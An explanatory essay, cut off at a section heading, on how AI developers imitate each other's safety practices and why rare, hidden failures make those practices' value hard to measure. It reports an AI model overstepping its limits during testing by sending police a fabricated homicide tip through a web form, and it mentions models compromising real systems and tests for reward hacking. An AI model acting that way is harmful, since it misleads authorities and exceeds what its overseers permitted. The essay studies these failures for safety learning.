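# How AI developers learn safety practices from each other when the payoffs are invisible

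## What AI developers copy, and why the results are hard to see

AI developers copy many of their safety measures from one another. Most of the leading ones now test their models for the same few dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, and publish similar policies on what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. In other industries, copying often works well because the copier soon finds out how the copied thing performs. A restaurant that takes a dish from a rival's menu knows within weeks whether customers like it. AI developers mostly don't get this feedback, because safety measures exist to prevent events that are rare, slow to arrive or easy to miss. A company can therefore copy a useless measure and keep it for years without finding out.

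A developer is a company that trains AI models, and a frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains the most capable ones. A deployer builds a product or service on a model, usually one that another company trained, as a bank does when it builds a customer-service chatbot on a developer's model. Official documents define these terms differently. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, counts anyone who designs, builds or adapts AI systems as a developer. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) defines a deployer as any organisation or person using an AI system under their own authority outside private life, so a shop that merely buys a chatbot also counts.

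A safety practice is a repeatable thing a firm does to prevent harm from its AI systems. Five of them come up constantly:

- Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model has knowledge or skills that could do serious damage, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack.
- In red-teaming, people or automated systems play the attacker and look for ways to make the model misbehave.
- A system card is a document in which a developer describes how it trained and tested a model and what the model's limits are.
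- Monitoring means watching a system while people use it, for signs of misuse or malfunction.
- A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them.

These practices differ in how directly they prevent harm. A monitor can block a dangerous answer itself. A test prevents harm only if somebody acts on the result, and a system card can help only by influencing the people who read it. Bengio and colleagues warn that risks may still be high even when a red team finds none, because flaws often escape testers, particularly those with little time or limited access to the model.

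### What a practice pays, and why nobody sees it

The payoff of a safety practice is a difference:

payoff = harm that occurs without the practice − harm that occurs with it

A developer releases a model either with a given safeguard or without it, and nobody can observe what would have happened under the other choice. Suppose a certain failure would cost $1 billion, and that its yearly chance of striking a company is 2% without a certain monitor and 1% with it. The monitor is then worth $10 million a year on average, probably far more than it costs to run. Yet a company would see no failure in 99 years out of 100 with the monitor and in 98 without it. A few years without a failure therefore give managers at either company almost no evidence about the monitor's value.

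How hard it is to see the results of a safety practice depends on the harm. If a chatbot insults customers every day, its deployer can turn on a filter for half of the customers and count the complaints from each half. Most of the severe harms that frontier safety frameworks cover can't be counted this way.

The results of safety practices are hard to see partly because the disasters they are meant to prevent are rare. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon. If no such attack follows, the safeguards may have stopped one, but it is also possible that nobody was planning one, or that the model would have been little use to the people who were. In each case, the record would show only that no attack occurred.

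Other harms appear long after the decision that allowed them. AI systems increasingly retrieve text from, learn from and add to the same body of information. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) treats this loop as part of what a safety programme must protect. Through it, a false claim that a chatbot publishes this year can turn up in a different system's answers years later. By then the chatbot's developer has replaced the model, and perhaps the checks it ran, and nobody can easily trace the error to a decision to check less carefully.

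The third obstacle is that a failure can be hidden, meaning that it has already happened but the firm, its peers or the public have not noticed. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, sent the Philadelphia police an invented witness tip about a real unsolved killing. Anthropic had set the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The company had forbidden the model to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes. The notification email went to spam. Neither the police nor the company knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, the date given in Novaknown's *Claude Was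 Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

Anyone counting such failures would have missed this one for 72 days. A review that Anthropic began on 23 July also found incidents in its cybersecurity tests going back to April. People discovered these failures by going back and reading the logs. A company with the same models and the same accidents that never checked its logs would have a cleaner record and look safer to outsiders.

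One firm can also know about a failure that is hidden from the rest. If a developer finds a fault in its monitor and fixes it without telling anyone, its competitors may go on using a monitor with the same fault, unaware that anything went wrong.

### How practices travel

Vicarious learning means changing what one does because of what other organisations did or suffered. A developer might adopt a test because a rival uses it, or because a rival was hurt by not having it. The developer learns something about the test's payoff only in the second case.

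AI developers can copy each other most openly through what they publish. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes tests for "reward hacking" (a model gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) and tests of how safely the models operate computers and write code. It also includes a detailed alignment assessment, the first in an Anthropic card, which looked for signs that the models might act against their makers' intentions. A competitor can read what Anthropic tested and found, then run the same kinds of test on its next model. But even Anthropic may not know whether its tests prevented any harm.

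People also carry practices with them when they change employers. Anthropic's founders, for instance, came from OpenAI. Staff who move bring knowledge that rarely appears in papers, such as how to design a test that produces usable results, or which findings worried their former colleagues. They also bring habits whose original reasons nobody remembers.

Safety practices also spread through vendors and evaluators. An outside firm that tests models for several developers will tend to use similar methods and equipment for all of them, so its mistakes can spread along with its skills. Relying on a partner's set-up is also risky. In the July 2026 case covered in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. This route probably matters most for deployers,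 since many of them never design a safety practice and instead use the filters and default settings that come with the model they buy.

Developers sometimes exchange practices directly. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes a joint exercise that year in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal evaluations on the other's models. The exercise covered only models that were already public, which limited the harm it could prevent.

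Industry bodies do the same thing on a larger scale. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 partly to identify and share best practices. By September 2026 OpenAI was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Later that month Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, described a proposed body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Such a body could require evidence before it endorses a practice, or it could simply write down what its members already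 do.

Finally, lawmakers can make one firm's practice mandatory for others. California did this in September 2025 with a law known as SB 53. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature found that major developers had already made frontier frameworks "an industry best practice", and the law now requires developers to publish them. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. They must describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and they can use a system card as the report that the law requires with each new model. The analysis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. Brookings, an American think tank, considers much of the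 law a codification of what the big companies already claimed to do. The law may still be worthwhile, since it forces laggards to disclose their practices and forbids materially false statements about them. But frameworks became a legal requirement without anyone having to show that they reduce harm.

AI developers can find out fairly easily what their rivals do, but they learn of their rivals' failures much less reliably. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from a research centre on AI governance, finds that current rules do not reliably ensure that incidents are reported, independently investigated or turned into lessons for the industry. The EU, for example, does not require developers to routinely share what they learn from an incident. Volunteers have built public databases of AI incidents, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points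 out that these lack the investigators who make aviation's records so useful. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, called for an international reporting pilot to help countries and companies learn from each other's failures (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026).

### Doing the same thing, doing what works, and knowing that it works

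Copying could leave every frontier developer with similar tests, monitors and framework headings. Some of this has already happened. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 alone. But shared practices would not necessarily have a positive payoff, and even if they did, developers might not know it. The phrase "best practice" makes it easy to confuse common practices with effective ones, because people use it both for what most respected firms do and for what prevents the most harm.

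Firms can adopt the same practice without it working. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied the *Challenger* shuttle disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and concluded that organisations can fully comply with their safety processes and still produce a catastrophe. Because they picked cases that ended badly, their study shows that compliance doesn't guarantee safety, but it can't be used to estimate how often compliance fails. In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue that safety claims about language models became acceptable more because of the practices that grew up around tools such as red-teaming than because of anything the tools could be shown to do. If they are right, an industry can come to trust a practice while its payoff remains unknown.

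Firms may also neglect practices that work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, firms copy each other too little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) concludes that companies could improve substantially by adopting their peers' leading practices. On governance, for instance, Anthropic's framework scored 49%, OpenAI's 35%, Microsoft's 25% and Amazon's 21%. But these scores are for documents, so Amazon could raise its score by writing a framework more like Anthropic's, and this might reduce actual harm a lot, a little or not at all.

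Other practices work without anyone being able to show it. Bengio and colleagues say there is limited evidence on how well AI risk management works in the real world, partly because of a lack of incident reporting and monitoring. Even firms with formal frameworks often have no system for connecting their incidents to their safety documents, according to research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Such a firm could have an excellent monitor and be unable to tell it from a poor one.

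In 1932 an American court found that the owners of a tugboat had breached their duty of care by sailing without a working radio receiver, although most tugs of the time had none. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites the case to show that common practice is no defence when it falls short of reasonable practice. The court could compare the cost of a radio with the value of the cargo lost for lack of one. For most AI safety practices, nobody can yet estimate the losses that would result from going without them. The more companies copy a practice, the harder those losses are to estimate, because fewer companies are left to show what happens without it.

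The question is whether converging on the same safety practices will lead firms to ones that work, and whether the firms will know that they work.

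## What a record without failures can show

When keyhole surgery became popular, some surgeons reported that none of their patients had died or had complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a short article in a medical journal, points out that a complication that never occurs in a series of operations can still occur in the next one. A surgeon with 20 clean operations and a surgeon with 2,000 both have a recorded failure rate of zero, but only the second has much evidence of being safe. The same applies to AI developers with clean records, and a developer that counts its model releases will have far fewer than 2,000.

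### The rule of three

The article recommends a rule of thumb from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, which turns a clean record into an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose that every release of a model has the same unknown chance p of leading to a serious failure, that the outcome of one release has no influence on the next, and that people notice every failure. A single release then goes well with probability 1 − p, and n releases in a row go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the more surprising a clean run becomes. Statisticians usually draw the line where the run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

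(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and the upper bound on the failure rate is

p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a developer with n releases and no failures can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. After 300 clean releases the bound is 1%, because at any higher rate a clean run that long would happen less than one time in twenty. After 60 releases the bound is 5%. After ten it is about 26% (the rule gives 30%, since it is less accurate at high failure rates).

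The bound is weaker than it sounds. However large n is, a clean record over n releases doesn't rule out a failure rate of 3/n, which would produce about three failures in the next n releases. Counting smaller units, such as conversations, doesn't help. If a model has handled a billion conversations without a catastrophe, the bound is three catastrophes per billion conversations, or three a month if it handles a billion conversations a month.

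The bound also doesn't show that a safety practice has a positive payoff, because it covers only how many failures occur with the practice, not how many would have occurred without it.

Some statisticians think people should not rely on the bound at all. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend starting with a prior and updating it as the record grows. A prior is a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, based on everything known before the record begins. They warn that cautious upper bounds can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a developer has made 300 clean releases with an old monitor and 30 with a new one. The bounds are 1% and 10%, so a manager who treated them as estimates would reject the new monitor just for being new. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that when people combine several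 such bounds, their pessimism compounds. These are good reasons not to treat the bound as a best guess, but a prior also has to be based on evidence, and there may be very little of it for a new kind of AI failure.

### Failures that nobody notices

The rule of three assumes that people notice every failure. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that those who could learn from a failure notice it once it has happened. A release now adds a failure to the record with probability p × d, and the same algebra gives

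p ≈ 3/(nd)

If people notice only one failure in ten, 300 clean releases no longer bound the failure rate at 1%. They bound it at 10%.

| Clean releases | Bound if people notice every failure | Bound if they notice half | Bound if they notice one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |

The value of d depends on who is looking. Anthropic's staff could find the false tip to the Philadelphia police by reading their own logs, while competitors had to wait for the company to announce it. The value also depends on the kind of failure. People will probably notice if an AI system shuts down a power station, but they may never notice that one has been giving slightly worse advice to certain customers.

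Firms rarely know their own detection rate, d, because they have no record of the failures they missed. They can estimate it by planting faults and counting how many their staff catch. Until they do, they can't tell a low failure rate from poor detection.

Poor detection can reverse a comparison between firms. Suppose 1% of one firm's releases fail and it notices 90% of those failures, while 2% of another firm's releases fail and it notices 20%. In 1,000 releases each, the first will typically record nine failures and the second four. A competitor comparing these records would probably copy the second firm, even though it fails twice as often.

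### Telling a better practice from a worse one

A firm that wants to copy the best practice needs to know more than whether failures are rare. It has to know which of two practices leads to fewer of them. Suppose that releases under practice A fail 1% of the time and releases under practice B fail 2% of the time. Researchers would normally accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of finding a real one (the power). The number of releases they need under each practice is about

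n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98] / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The square brackets contain the random variation in the outcomes, and the denominator is the square of the difference the researchers hope to detect. Halving that difference therefore roughly quadruples the number of releases needed, if the variation stays about the same.

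Comparing the two practices would take about 4,600 releases in total. An industry that makes 60 releases a year would need about 77 years to make that many, and would have around 70 serious failures in that time. If only one failure in ten became known, the comparison would take nearly 800 years.

Even this is optimistic, since it assumes that releases get their practices at random, when in fact developers choose them. A developer might adopt the stricter practice because its models are more dangerous, and then have more failures than its rivals even though the practice works.

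Large differences are much easier to find. If practice B failed 10% of the time instead of 2%, about 100 releases under each practice would be enough, and the same industry would reach that number in a little over three years. Developers can therefore learn from experience fairly quickly that a practice is terrible, but experience won't help them much in ranking several decent ones.

Managers usually grow a little more confident with each year without a failure, rather than waiting for statistical significance. The likelihood ratio measures how much more confident they should be. It is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Suppose a firm thinks its practice is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1% or 2%, and then sees no failures in 60 releases.

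- If the rate is 1%, the chance of this is 0.99^60, or about 55%.
- If the rate is 2%, the chance is 0.98^60, or about 30%.

The ratio is about 1.8, so the firm should be 65% confident that it has the better practice, up from 50%. If people notice only one failure in ten, the ratio falls to 1.06, and a year without a reported failure anywhere in the industry should raise the firm's confidence only to between 51% and 52%. The firm would need about 295 releases in a row without a failure to reach odds of 20 to 1, assuming every failure is detected. Even if its practice is the better one, the chance of such a run is only 5%.

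### Pooling the records of several firms

Developers can get more data by combining their records. A developer with ten clean releases has an upper bound of about 26% on its failure rate, but six such developers together have 60 clean releases and a bound of 5%.

American pilots already send confidential reports of dangerous events to a national system. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, explains that analysts can then find patterns in rare events that a single airline might dismiss as isolated. The system removes the airlines' names so that pilots from competing companies will report, but this also prevents anyone from using the data to correct a problem specific to one airline. Because reporting is voluntary, a change in the number of reports doesn't reliably show whether flying has become safer. Pooled AI incident reports could likewise reveal new kinds of failure, but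 nobody could turn them into a failure rate without knowing d.

Pooling records also helps less when firms tend to succeed and fail together. Six developers using the same monitor test it more than one would, but if it has a flaw that none of them has triggered, all six records will be clean for the same reason. That shared flaw could later cause a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several firms or safeguards fail together.

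A standard formula gives a rough idea of the loss. Treat each firm's record as one measurement, and let r be the correlation between any two of them, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always move together. Averaging m unrelated measurements divides the variance by m. When the measurements are correlated, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. So m firms supply as much information as this many independent ones:

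m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Six firms with a correlation of 0.5 count as 6/3.5, or about 1.7 independent firms. Adding more firms hardly helps, because a hundred would count as 1.98 and no number could count as more than two. If each of the six had made 50 clean releases, the 300 releases would count as about 86 independent ones, and the bound would rise from 1% to roughly 3.5%.

The 0.5 figure is only an illustration, but copying raises the correlation. When developers adopt each other's tests, hire the same evaluators and buy the same monitors, each firm's record adds less to what the others already know. An industry that copies a practice widely therefore loses some of the evidence that could have shown whether the practice was worth copying.

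Firms that never copied each other would still not be fully independent. Software engineers once hoped to build extremely reliable systems by having separate teams write versions of the same program, so that the others could outvote a faulty one. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reviews experiments in which this helped, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Teams sometimes made similar mistakes. Some inputs were also harder than others, so an input that made one version fail was more likely to make another fail. AI safeguards probably share this problem, since an unusually clever attack may get past several monitors that different companies designed separately.

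### When the models keep changing

All of these calculations assume that past and future releases have the same chance of failure, but AI developers keep changing the models they release. A monitor may have a perfect record of stopping a model from giving out instructions for a biological weapon because the model never knew enough to write them. That record is almost no evidence of how well the monitor will work on a more knowledgeable successor.

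Littlewood and Strigini discuss this problem for software in general. They imagine a development method that has succeeded in all n projects so far, and an observer who began with no idea how often it works. The observer should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance that the eleventh project fails. This assumes that the eleventh project resembles the first ten, which Littlewood and Strigini think is probably false. They point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software products are.

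Suppose a release loses half its value as evidence each year. At 60 releases a year, the industry's record could never be worth more than 60 + 30 + 15 + …, or 120 releases. Even a century without failures would not bring the bound below 2.5%. The 77-year comparison between practices A and B would never be finished, because old evidence would lose its value before enough new evidence came in.

A developer that fixes a flaw in its monitor may introduce a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to rule this out seems to be running the repaired system for a long time without failure.

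A firm's past record is better evidence about a new system when the firm has changed less. Engineers in other fields often make each new design a small modification of one they already trust. This gives some confidence in software too, though less. An AI developer could similarly keep its monitor fixed while it changes the model, or the reverse, so that if something went wrong, it would at least know which of the two had changed. But a developer trying to make its next model much more capable has limited room to keep changes small.

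### Failures that must almost never happen

For the worst failures, even a rate of 1% per release would be far too high. A common, long-standing requirement in civil aviation is that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that even this would leave about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

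In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to confirm by testing that software has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. Testers would wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure would be too few for a trustworthy estimate.

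Finding and fixing faults one at a time doesn't solve the problem, because testers find the most frequent faults first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to appear. Butler and Finelli extended the trend in data from six programs and estimated that testers would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find the last fault they had to remove. Littlewood and Strigini mention some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

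AI developers can accumulate hours of testing much faster than aircraft makers can, because they can run many copies of a model at once. But those hours are evidence of safety only if the test inputs resemble those the model will receive in use, and nobody has a representative sample of future attempts to cause a catastrophe with an AI model.

How far confidence can outrun the evidence depends on what people believed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini show that if someone starts with no beliefs about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another t hours is

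t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If an observer starts with no strong belief about a program's reliability, 1,000 hours without failure give it a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000. The observer can be 99% sure only that it will survive the next ten. Anyone who concludes from the same record that the program will probably last a million hours must have started with a belief nearly that strong. That belief needs a scientific basis, such as a well-tested theory of how the system behaves. Otherwise, two developers with identical clean records can reach opposite conclusions about catastrophic risk, with no way to tell from the records who is right.

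### How people judge risks they have rarely seen

People also give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from experience. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) tested this with 100 students in Israel. Half read the odds and payoffs of pairs of gambles. The other half saw only two buttons, which they could press as often as they liked to sample payoffs before choosing one gamble to play for real money.

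One of the choices resembled a decision about whether to pay for a safety practice. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, an average loss of 3.2 points. Among students who read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by pressing buttons. In the button-pressing group, all twelve students who had seen the big loss less often than its 10% chance would predict took the gamble, as did six of the thirteen who had seen it at least as often as predicted.

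The main reason was that people stopped sampling too soon. They typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in total before choosing, and across the study's six problems, 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its odds predicted. Recent results also influenced them more than earlier ones. The payoffs in the second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

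A manager who has been through three years without a disaster has about as little experience of one as a student who has pressed a button a few times and seen nothing happen. Executives do differ from students playing for small sums, and a developer can hire statisticians to do the arithmetic.

Psychologists disagree about whether small samples fully explain why people underweight rare events. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) reports that Fox and Hadar attributed the underweighting to sampling error, meaning that people judged what they saw accurately but had seen too few rare events. Barron and Ursino argue that sampling error doesn't explain all of it. If Fox and Hadar are right, developers could correct most of the problem by giving managers the industry's pooled record. But on Barron and Ursino's account, managers may neglect a rare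 disaster even when it appears in their own experience about as often as its probability predicts.

### Getting more out of a few events

Organisations can't wait centuries for a better sample, so they try to learn more from the few events they have. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways they do this. They can experience an event more richly, or they can simulate experience they haven't had, for example by imagining how a near miss might have ended. However, people can also take a near miss as proof that they are safe.

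According to *Experiencing Rare and Unusual Events Richly* (Beck and Plowman, 2009), members of an organisation experience an event richly when they examine more aspects of it as it unfolds, collect more interpretations from different people, and consider different preferences about its outcome. Engineers might draw several lessons from the false tip that Anthropic's model sent to police. One might conclude that the model's instructions should have banned filling in forms. Another might say that no list of bans can be complete, and that the model should have recognised the harm in sending police an invented tip. A third might worry most about how long the tip sat unnoticed in the logs. Each interpretation suggests a different safety practice. People may also disagree about how bad the event was, since some will care mostly about the damage and others about the company not knowing what its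 model was doing.

Beck and Plowman think that organisations lose many such readings because only senior managers' interpretations count. They want middle managers to bring out disagreements early and reconcile them later. They develop this theory using the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, but one case can't show that the approach prevents accidents.

Studying one event closely is also no substitute for seeing more events. It can show how a failure happened but not how often to expect another, and a firm with no known failures has none to study. The explanation can also be wrong. Tamuz, who co-wrote the 1991 paper, later pointed out that investigators of a single accident may struggle to tell which earlier conditions helped cause it and which were coincidental.

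March and colleagues see a tension between agreeing on what an event meant and interpreting it correctly. An organisation needs some agreement, because its engineers have to settle on a lesson before they can change their practice together. But people can agree on a false lesson as easily as a true one, and the more settled it becomes, the less reason anyone has to look for another. The same applies to an industry. If every developer concluded that the false police tip happened only because there was no ban on forms, they would probably all add the ban, and the next year without failures would seem to confirm that conclusion.

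## How practices get credit for results they did not cause

In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner gave caged pigeons food at regular intervals, regardless of what they did. *Superstitious Learning Revisited* (Zollo, 2005) reports that the birds began to repeat what they had been doing when the food first appeared, such as pecking at one part of the cage or walking in circles. Later experiments found a weaker form of this effect in people.

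Organisations can make the same mistake. They tend to repeat routines they associate with success and drop those they associate with failure. In *Organizational Learning*, Levitt and March (1988) use the term superstitious learning for cases where people feel strongly that they have learned something but have misread how their actions relate to the results. An AI developer that runs a certain test before each release and then sees no disaster is in much the same position as the pigeons, because the disaster would probably not have happened without the test either.

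### How confidence grows without evidence

A simple model shows how this works. Let w be a firm's confidence in a practice, from 0 (none) to 1 (certainty). Each good outcome closes a fraction a of the gap between the firm's confidence and certainty:

new w = w + a(1 − w)

If a is 0.1 and the firm starts at 0.5, the first good outcome raises w to 0.55 and the second to 0.595. After n good outcomes in a row, starting from w₀, confidence is

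w = 1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − a)^n

Ten good outcomes raise the firm's confidence in the monitor from 0.5 to 1 − 0.5 × 0.9^10, or about 0.83. The formula doesn't account for what would have happened without the monitor, so those outcomes raise confidence as much for a monitor that does nothing as for one that works. If good outcomes are equally likely with and without the monitor, they are no evidence that it works, and the firm's confidence should have stayed at 0.5.

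Failures don't solve the problem. Suppose each one lowers confidence by the same fraction, from w to (1 − a)w, and that a share p of outcomes are failures. In the long run confidence settles around the level at which the average rise equals the average fall:

(1 − p) × a(1 − w) = p × a × w

This gives w = 1 − p, so the firm's confidence in the practice settles at the share of years without a failure. If failures occur in 2% of years without a monitor and 1% of years with a good one, a firm with a useless monitor becomes about 98% confident in it, and a firm with a good one about 99%. When the firm notices only a fraction d of its failures, its confidence settles at 1 − pd instead. A firm that has a useless monitor and notices one failure in ten would reach 99.8%, making it more confident than a firm that has a good monitor and notices every failure.

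Real managers don't follow a formula, and some would ask what the monitor had caught. But Levitt and March describe the same pattern. They write that in very good times, only an exceptionally bad routine will lead an organisation to fail. An organisation that always succeeds becomes committed to the routines it happened to start with.

The model also reproduces this. Suppose a firm has two monitors, trusts each at 0.5, picks one at random and from then on uses whichever it trusts more. One good outcome raises its trust in the monitor it picked to 0.55, and the firm then has no reason to try the other, even if the other is much better. After ten good outcomes, it would take five failures in a row to bring that trust back below 0.5. If those failures are catastrophes, the firm may not survive five of them.

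Using a monitor strengthens the commitment to it. Staff get better at using it, so an untried alternative looks clumsy when they first test it, which Levitt and March call a competency trap. Even a failure may not end the commitment, because people who favour a policy tend to blame its failures on not having pursued it vigorously enough. If a monitor missed an attack, its supporters might ask for more monitoring of the same kind, and nobody could tell from that one attack whether they were right.

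Superstition can also make firms abandon useful practices. An organisation that fails whatever it does keeps switching routines in search of one that works. If users get around a developer's safeguards within days of every release, the developer might drop a safeguard that had at least been slowing those users down.

### Banks that trusted their own record

Zollo looked for superstitious learning in bank acquisitions. In 1996 Zollo surveyed the 250 largest bank holding companies in the United States, and the final analysis covered 167 acquisitions by 29 of them between 1986 and 1995. Managers rated each of their bank's acquisitions on a five-point scale from "many problems" to "great". For each new acquisition, Zollo calculated the percentage of the bank's earlier acquisitions that its managers had rated in the top two grades. Zollo then compared the bank's stock returns over the 36 months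 after the new acquisition with those of companies of similar size and market-to-book ratio.

Managers' satisfaction with past acquisitions did not appear to reflect skill, because banks whose managers were more satisfied did worse in their next acquisition. When perceived past success was one standard deviation higher, three-year returns were about 21 percentage points lower. The managers' ratings also had almost no correlation (0.06) with how the bank's shares had performed after the acquisitions they were rating.

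The negative relationship could have other explanations. Very good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, and banks that were unhappy with earlier purchases may have worked harder on the next. Zollo therefore checked whether the relationship grew stronger with experience, as it should if managers were gaining confidence faster than competence. For a bank with average experience, a one standard deviation increase in perceived success was associated with returns about 14 points lower. The difference was about 32 points for a bank with experience one standard deviation above average, and it disappeared for a bank one standard deviation below.

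Perceived success also did less harm in banks that had made more varied acquisitions, and in banks that had created more documents and tools, such as checklists, manuals and staffing models. Zollo found that the harm disappeared at one standard deviation above the average number of these tools. Writing a manual may force managers to spell out why they think a step works. But well-run banks may write more manuals and also avoid the harm for other reasons, and a survey can't separate these explanations.

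Only 29 banks made the 167 acquisitions, and their three-year periods often overlapped, so the results provide less evidence than 167 independent cases would. Investors may also have already paid high prices for shares in banks with good reputations, which would make later disappointment more likely. Still, the managers evidently had little idea which of their acquisitions had gone well by the market's measure, and their good opinions of past acquisitions did not predict later success.

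Zollo (2009), in *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, reports the same pattern and expects it in rare, complex decisions because people find it hard to work out which of their actions caused the result and often can't tell whether the result was good. In an earlier version of the paper, Zollo suggests that managers who can't judge their results use how much experience they have as a substitute. A developer that has put ten models through the same test will know how to run it, but its staff may mistake this for knowing that the test prevents harm.

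### When the result is many steps away

Most safety practices are several steps removed from the harm they are meant to prevent. Researchers design a test, the test influences a decision about a safeguard, and the safeguard may stop an attack years later. Working out how much each step contributed to the result is what computer scientists call the credit assignment problem.

Denrell, Fang and Levinthal (2004), in *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths*, built a model of how organisations might solve it. Their organisation doesn't wait for the final result. It gives an action credit for leading to a situation that its members already believe to be promising. The rule, which comes from research on machine learning, is

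Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [R + γ × Q(s′, a′)]

Here Q(s, a) is the believed value of taking action a in situation s. The action brings an immediate reward R, which may be zero, and leads to a new situation s′. Q(s′, a′) is the believed value of the best action available there. The learning rate α sets how quickly beliefs change, and γ sets how much of the next step's believed value is credited to the step before. When R is zero, the organisation learns only from its beliefs about what comes next.

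Passing credit backwards usually works well. In the simulations, an organisation made ten yes-or-no choices and had to find the only one of the 1,024 possible combinations that brought a reward, changing at most one choice at a time. The first search took more than 1,000 steps on average. After 100 searches, organisations that passed credit backwards needed about 22 steps, compared with about 192 for those that learned only from immediate rewards.

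Some organisations passed credit back too far. Those that credited the last 30 steps before each success improved quickly at first but ended up slower than those that credited one step at a time, because they had turned 30 steps of mostly aimless wandering into a routine. New staff with no beliefs about the routine could eventually improve it, but searches got much longer first. In one simulation that credited the last 50 steps, replacing about a tenth of the staff made searches roughly ten times longer for a while, and eventually only a few steps shorter than before.

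Every search in the model ends at the real reward, which keeps beliefs tied to reality. But a developer may never learn whether its safeguard stopped an attack, and then the same learning rule can spread a mistaken value to earlier actions. Suppose its staff value a passed test at 10, although the test predicts nothing and a pass is really worth 0. With α at 0.2 and γ at 0.9, the value of an action that leads to a pass starts at 0, rises to 1.8 after one pass and 3.24 after two, and approaches 9. The value of the action before it approaches 8.1.

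The wrong belief has now spread backwards, perhaps from the test to the monitor that engineers adjusted to pass it, and then to the monitor's supplier. People at each step can point to the next one as evidence that they are doing well. A visible failure would lower the value people place on passing the test, and the rule would then gradually lower the value they place on the monitor and its supplier. This correction doesn't begin if the failure stays hidden.

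### Near misses that look like successes

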